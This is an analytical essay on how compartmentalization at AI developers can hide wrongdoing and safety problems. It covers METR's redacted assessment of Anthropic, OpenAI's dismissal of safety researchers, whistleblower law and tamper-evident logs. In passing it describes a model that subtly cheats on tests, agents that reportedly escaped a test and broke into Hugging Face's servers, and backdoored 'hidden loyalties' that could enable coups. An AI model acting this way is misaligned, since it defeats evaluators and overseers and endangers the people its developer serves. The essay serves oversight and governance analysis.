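The largest change could be in how many people need to know the methods. If each person who knows a method has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 9.5 percent with 500 people and about 1 percent with 50. If a leak still lost the developer three months, even perfect compartments among those 50 people would save only about a day a year on average. The developer would have more reason to worry about what the agents can read and who can give them instructions.

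## Does compartmentalization hide wrongdoing and safety problems?

The break-even calculation counts leaks and lost research time, but not the wrongdoing and safety problems that compartments can hide. A boundary that keeps a spy away from a team's files also keeps out colleagues, safety researchers and outside evaluators who might notice something wrong in them. A developer can give a few named reviewers access to all its compartments at little risk to security. The harder problem is that executives usually choose the reviewers and decide how much they can publish.

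### How a compartment can hide a problem

Suppose the team behind the secret ALPINE recipe finds that its newest model subtly cheats on tests. The people who know about it built the model, face the same deadline and may own stock whose value depends on the launch. A safety researcher elsewhere in the company might recognize the behavior from an earlier model but can't see the results and doesn't know to ask about them, so the problem could reach customers even if nobody lies.

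People outside the company see even less. Developers use new models internally for weeks or months before release, as Delaney and colleagues point out, and may withhold some to avoid helping competitors. Some employees also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. An employee could use one to plan a cyberattack, and nobody outside the company would know that the model existed.

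The US government's Stellar Wind program is a well-documented case of a compartment hiding a mistake. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect certain communications without a warrant, and the White House tightly controlled who could know about the program. Until May 2003 one lawyer, John Yoo, did the Justice Department's legal analysis of it, and his immediate boss did not have access. Two lawyers who gained access later in 2003 found that Yoo's memos misdescribed some of what the NSA was doing. In March 2004 the department refused to certify the program as lawful, and Bush changed it. The department's inspector general later called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate."

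The Navy's A-12, a stealth attack aircraft developed in a special access program, is a less clear case. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney gave Congress a reassuring account of it in April 1990. About five weeks later the contractors admitted that it would be late and cost more than the contract allowed, and Cheney canceled it in January 1991. Secrecy limited how many outsiders could check the figures. But a Navy inquiry put much of the blame on officials who had seen warnings and played them down, which also happens in programs that aren't secret.

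The lawsuit that followed is better evidence against secrecy. The contractors argued that the government had not told them how hard stealth was to build, though it already knew from other secret aircraft. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that no court could decide this claim without exposing state secrets, so nobody established whether compartmentalization had contributed to the failure.

### What would reviewers cost in security?

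Defenders of compartmentalization reply that a developer can add reviewers to the access lists. The Stellar Wind case supports this argument, because giving two more lawyers access was enough to expose an error that had lasted about two years.

A few reviewers would add little risk unless foreign intelligence services targeted them. In the earlier example of 2,000 staff in ten equal compartments, adding five reviewers who can open every compartment would raise the expected share exposed each year from 3.9 percent to 4.0 percent. If targeting raised each reviewer's risk from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100, the share would be 8.6 percent. Reviewers therefore need at least as much protection as the staff they review.

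Attackers have already shown interest in outside reviewers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, works with several leading developers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

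Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would get access like an employee's. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the power to require redactions.

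### Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment

METR soon had to use the arrangement on the sensitive question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, METR saw unreleased models' test scores and internal measurements from training, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't given the chance.

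In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

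That right is valuable because it at least lets readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. They have to take a good deal on trust, because METR also found that another expert might have interpreted much of the hidden evidence differently. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

Even so, the access told the public something it would not otherwise have learned. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had made its research faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but said the company might already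 have crossed its own early warning threshold. An evaluator with privileged access can evidently still disagree with its host in public. In May, after seeing nonpublic evidence about an earlier risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The terms of outside review vary. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October review of another part of the August report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from what the report notes, the companies withheld nothing that mattered to its conclusions, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).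 Outside review therefore doesn't always require heavy redaction. Redaction was heaviest where the evidence concerned know-how, which is the asset a reader could most easily use.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the complete November assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that reasons not to publish material don't rule out showing it to Parliament in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

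Byrne's distinction is sound, but a committee and its staff are probably more likely to leak a document than six evaluators working on Anthropic's equipment, and they may be less able to judge it. Anthropic could instead let a technical adviser chosen by the committee read the full assessment at the company's offices and report whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. This would give the committee a second opinion without Anthropic having to send out a copy.

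### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Three people lost their jobs at OpenAI over a dispute about information for an outside evaluator. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on October 2 that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

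OpenAI wrote on October 9 that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what the researchers had shared or which policy they had broken.

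The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in after some of its AI agents escaped a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. He added that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

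The public can't tell who is right, because neither side has published the policy or the messages. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish someone for sending secrets to an outsider, even one it works with, but it can also use a vague confidentiality rule against people whose views it dislikes.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may have frightened other staff. The three researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate in ways" that had been normal at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They have an interest in making that claim, but it is plausible. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong may answer an evaluator's next question as briefly as possible. A developer could reduce this fear with a written rule that staff may answer any question from an approved evaluator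 on an approved system, and that the evaluator is responsible for keeping the answer secret.

### Senior insiders and secret loyalties

Compartments restrict junior staff most and senior executives least. A chief executive can usually ask to join any project, and a head of security may be able to change the access lists. Either could also use secrecy as a plausible excuse to keep other people out.

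*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why hidden wrongdoing could become much more dangerous as AI improves. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or talk. A small group that controls very capable AI systems could use them to replace most of those people. The paper describes three ways this could happen: leaders could openly build AI systems that obey only them, someone could hide a loyalty in systems that appear to serve everybody, or a few people could have exclusive use of AI capabilities that nobody else can match.

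A hidden loyalty in a model would be a kind of backdoor. If developers used that model to build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on. No such model is publicly known, and the argument assumes AI that can do most of the work of a government or an army.

Compartmentalization can help a plot because fewer people see each step. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. If the plot needs 50 engineers, the chance that at least one reports it is about 92 percent. If three people and many AI agents are enough, the chance is about 14 percent. The three would also probably be friends or loyal subordinates of the plot's leader, making a report even less likely.

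But a developer without internal boundaries would let many more people tamper with its models. The solution is to apply the boundaries to executives too. A chief executive rarely needs to edit training data or weights, so the system can deny them that access and require approval from people they can't dismiss on their own. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to have independent experts test models for hidden loyalties and to tell several outside parties what their most capable systems can do.

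### Reporting channels, inspectors and logs

Employees who see a problem need a safe way to report it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected reporting channels from ISL2 upward, partly because a worried employee without one may go to the press. Complaints should reach someone with access to the relevant compartment who can check them. They shouldn't go only through managers, since a complaint may be about a manager.

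American law gives whistleblowers some protection. Under California's SB 53, developers may not punish employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Since 2016, a federal law has protected people from trade secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Neither law treats a private evaluator such as METR as a protected recipient, and the federal law doesn't protect someone who reports conduct that is dangerous but legal. Whistleblower laws also can't help when compartments have kept employees from noticing a problem.

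Inspectors can look for wrongdoing and safety problems if they can choose what to examine, but the developer currently decides whether to let them in. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. A month later, the company announced wider access for METR. An evaluator that can lose its access may also soften its criticism, although METR's reviews show no obvious sign of that. A regulator with a legal right of entry would be in a stronger position, but it would need technical staff, who can earn far more at AI companies.

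SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act already require developers to report on the risks of using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Companies have wide discretion over what these reports contain, as Delaney and colleagues note. The reports on access controls that they propose would fill part of that gap. They want these reports kept confidential because a description of the safeguards could show a malicious employee how to get around them.

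Inspectors also need records that nobody has edited. Joshua Schulte deleted logs at the CIA to hide what he had done, and a senior executive could order someone to do the same. To guard against this, the developer can store in each log entry a hash of the entry before it. If an executive changes entry 300, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 301. The executive could recalculate every later entry, so the developer also sends the newest hash to an outside party every hour. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents, but the outside party can later use it to prove that someone has rewritten the log.

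This method reveals changes to entries made before the last hash went out. It can't reveal an action that the system never recorded, such as work on a computer excluded from logging. The alerts also have to reach people who can act against an executive, perhaps a board committee or a regulator, because a security team that reports to the chief executive may hesitate to investigate.
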